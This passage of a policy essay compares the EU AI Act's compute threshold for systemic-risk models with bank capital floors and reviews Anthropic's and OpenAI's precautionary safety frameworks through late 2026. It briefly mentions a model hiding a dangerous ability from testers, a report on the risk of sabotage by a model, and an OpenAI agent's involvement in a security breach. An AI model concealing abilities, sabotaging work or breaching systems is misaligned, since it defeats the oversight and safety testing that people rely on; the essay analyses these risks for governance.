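A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. With 300 billion parameters and 6 trillion fragments, the result is 1.08 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. Under Article 52, as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. That deadline can fall before training ends, according to another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and nobody can fully evaluate a model that early.

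The provider can contest the presumption but bears the burden of proving, from the model's capabilities, that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

The guidelines also cover *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, using much less computation than the large one's training took. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the guidelines count the large model's computation as well as the small one's when deciding whether the small one is a general-purpose model. If the Commission counts the same way for the 10²⁵ threshold, a provider cannot avoid it by releasing only a distilled version.

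The guidelines are more lenient towards a company that modifies somebody else's model. As a guide, the company becomes a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original computation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the cutoff is 2 × 10²⁵. If the model poses systemic risk and the company can't know or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Removing a model's safeguards could take far less computation.

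### How far the threshold works as a floor

The presumption partly works like a floor, because a low evaluation does not remove the duties by itself. A provider whose tests find nothing dangerous still has to notify the Commission and persuade it that the model should be exempt. Falling below the computation threshold doesn't guarantee exemption either, because the Commission can still designate the model.

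However, the evidence that can remove the duties concerns the model's capabilities, and much of it will come from the provider's own tests. The EU's concession for companies without a credit rating has the same weakness, because it lets a bank's own model lower the benchmark meant to check that model. A capital floor would not change however well a bank argued that its loans were safe. How much this weakness matters for AI models depends on how hard the Commission is to persuade.

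The threshold also sorts models into two classes without setting a risk level for either. A model that took 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and one that took 100 times as many fall under the same presumption, and no formula based on computation sets a minimum for the provider's risk assessment of either model. Basel rules that worked this way would use a bank's size to decide whether it needed capital, then let the bank set the amount with its own models.

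### Is computation a good enough measure?

The main objection is that the amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to what a model can do. Counting the original model's computation partly addresses the worry about distillation, but this is harder when a company trains its model on answers from another company's model, because it may not know how much computation the other company used.

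The training total also leaves out computation done after training, which is a bigger gap. A model can often do better if it works on a problem for longer or makes more attempts. The 20 attempts at writing malware, for example, would add nothing to the total.

Training methods also improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations to train would take 3.3 × 10²⁴ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years. A fixed threshold would miss more and more models with that ability. Anthropic used to schedule its full assessments partly by *effective compute*, which adjusts for such gains. Effective compute measures ability better, but someone has to estimate the adjustment, so it is easier to dispute.

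The threshold can also burden harmless models. A large model with little knowledge of biology or hacking may still cross it, and its provider must then comply or argue for an exemption. The requirement is then stricter than the model's risk warrants, as when a capital floor binds on a safe loan book.

Supporters of compute thresholds reply that no other measure takes as little effort, is available as early or is as hard to fake. Suppose 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. They would take 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, and a developer would struggle to hide that much computing from its cloud supplier or accountants. But the Commission depends first on the developer to notify it, so compute is better described as easy to check than as hard to fake. A developer can also stop just short of the threshold.

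The reply seems right for deciding whose models need close examination, because that decision has to come early and a mistake in either direction can be corrected later. It is a much weaker argument for using computation to decide how dangerous a model is. But computation is like a good benchmark in one way, because its errors have different causes from the tests' errors.

### Stronger safeguards when in doubt

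Developers' precautionary rules are based on test results and set out what to do when those results are unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy required these safeguards for any model that had reached a dangerous level of ability or that the company had not shown to be sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them.

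The safeguards aimed to stop people from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Separate programs checked questions and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of harmful information. More than 100 security controls protected the model from theft, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems. Anthropic accepted that the checks would require moderately more computing and sometimes block legitimate questions. It could also remove the safeguards if further tests showed the model didn't need them.

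OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI makes such decisions under its Preparedness Framework, and had first applied the second version that April (OpenAI, 2025).

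Unlike a capital floor, these rules depend on how strong the evidence is, much like the method that copies the old policy where records are few. A confident but wrong test result therefore removes the precaution, as would happen if a model hid an ability so well that the testers felt sure it was absent.

Doubt also doesn't always lead to stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling out that it had was becoming harder and more subjective. It responded by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

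### The rules in late 2026

Anthropic's policy has since moved away from fixed requirements. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force when Opus 4 was released, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The July 2026 version separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following". It reasons that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

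One part of the current policy works like a floor. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, so the details may change but the measures must stay at least as robust. For models with more dangerous abilities, the policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. Anthropic had found lists of required controls "overly rigid" for future models. Flexibility helps if the argument is sound, but a list would still give some protection if the argument were wrong.

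The threshold for automated research now applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that AI plausibly helped to cause. On 10 November 2026 the company announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Zinner points out that waiting for benchmark results could make a safety decision lag behind the work it is meant to govern. Acting on a forecast avoids that delay, but outsiders can't check the forecast because Anthropic has not published enough of its evidence. Under the policy, the response to meeting the threshold includes keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of trouble.

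OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, after one of its agents was involved in a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face and a new model, Astra, approached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model is at that level if, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring requires about 20% more computation.

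Astra is the closest case to a test of these precautions. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities and paused some internal development, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026). On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. Waiting for that conclusion would have delayed the precautions by 25 days.

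That is a single case, and OpenAI judged it with its own tests. There is very little evidence on whether any of these rules has prevented harm. The study of German banks could compare the banks' estimates with actual defaults, but there is no similar record of catastrophes for AI models. If nobody ever makes a weapon with Claude Opus 4's help, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have needed them.
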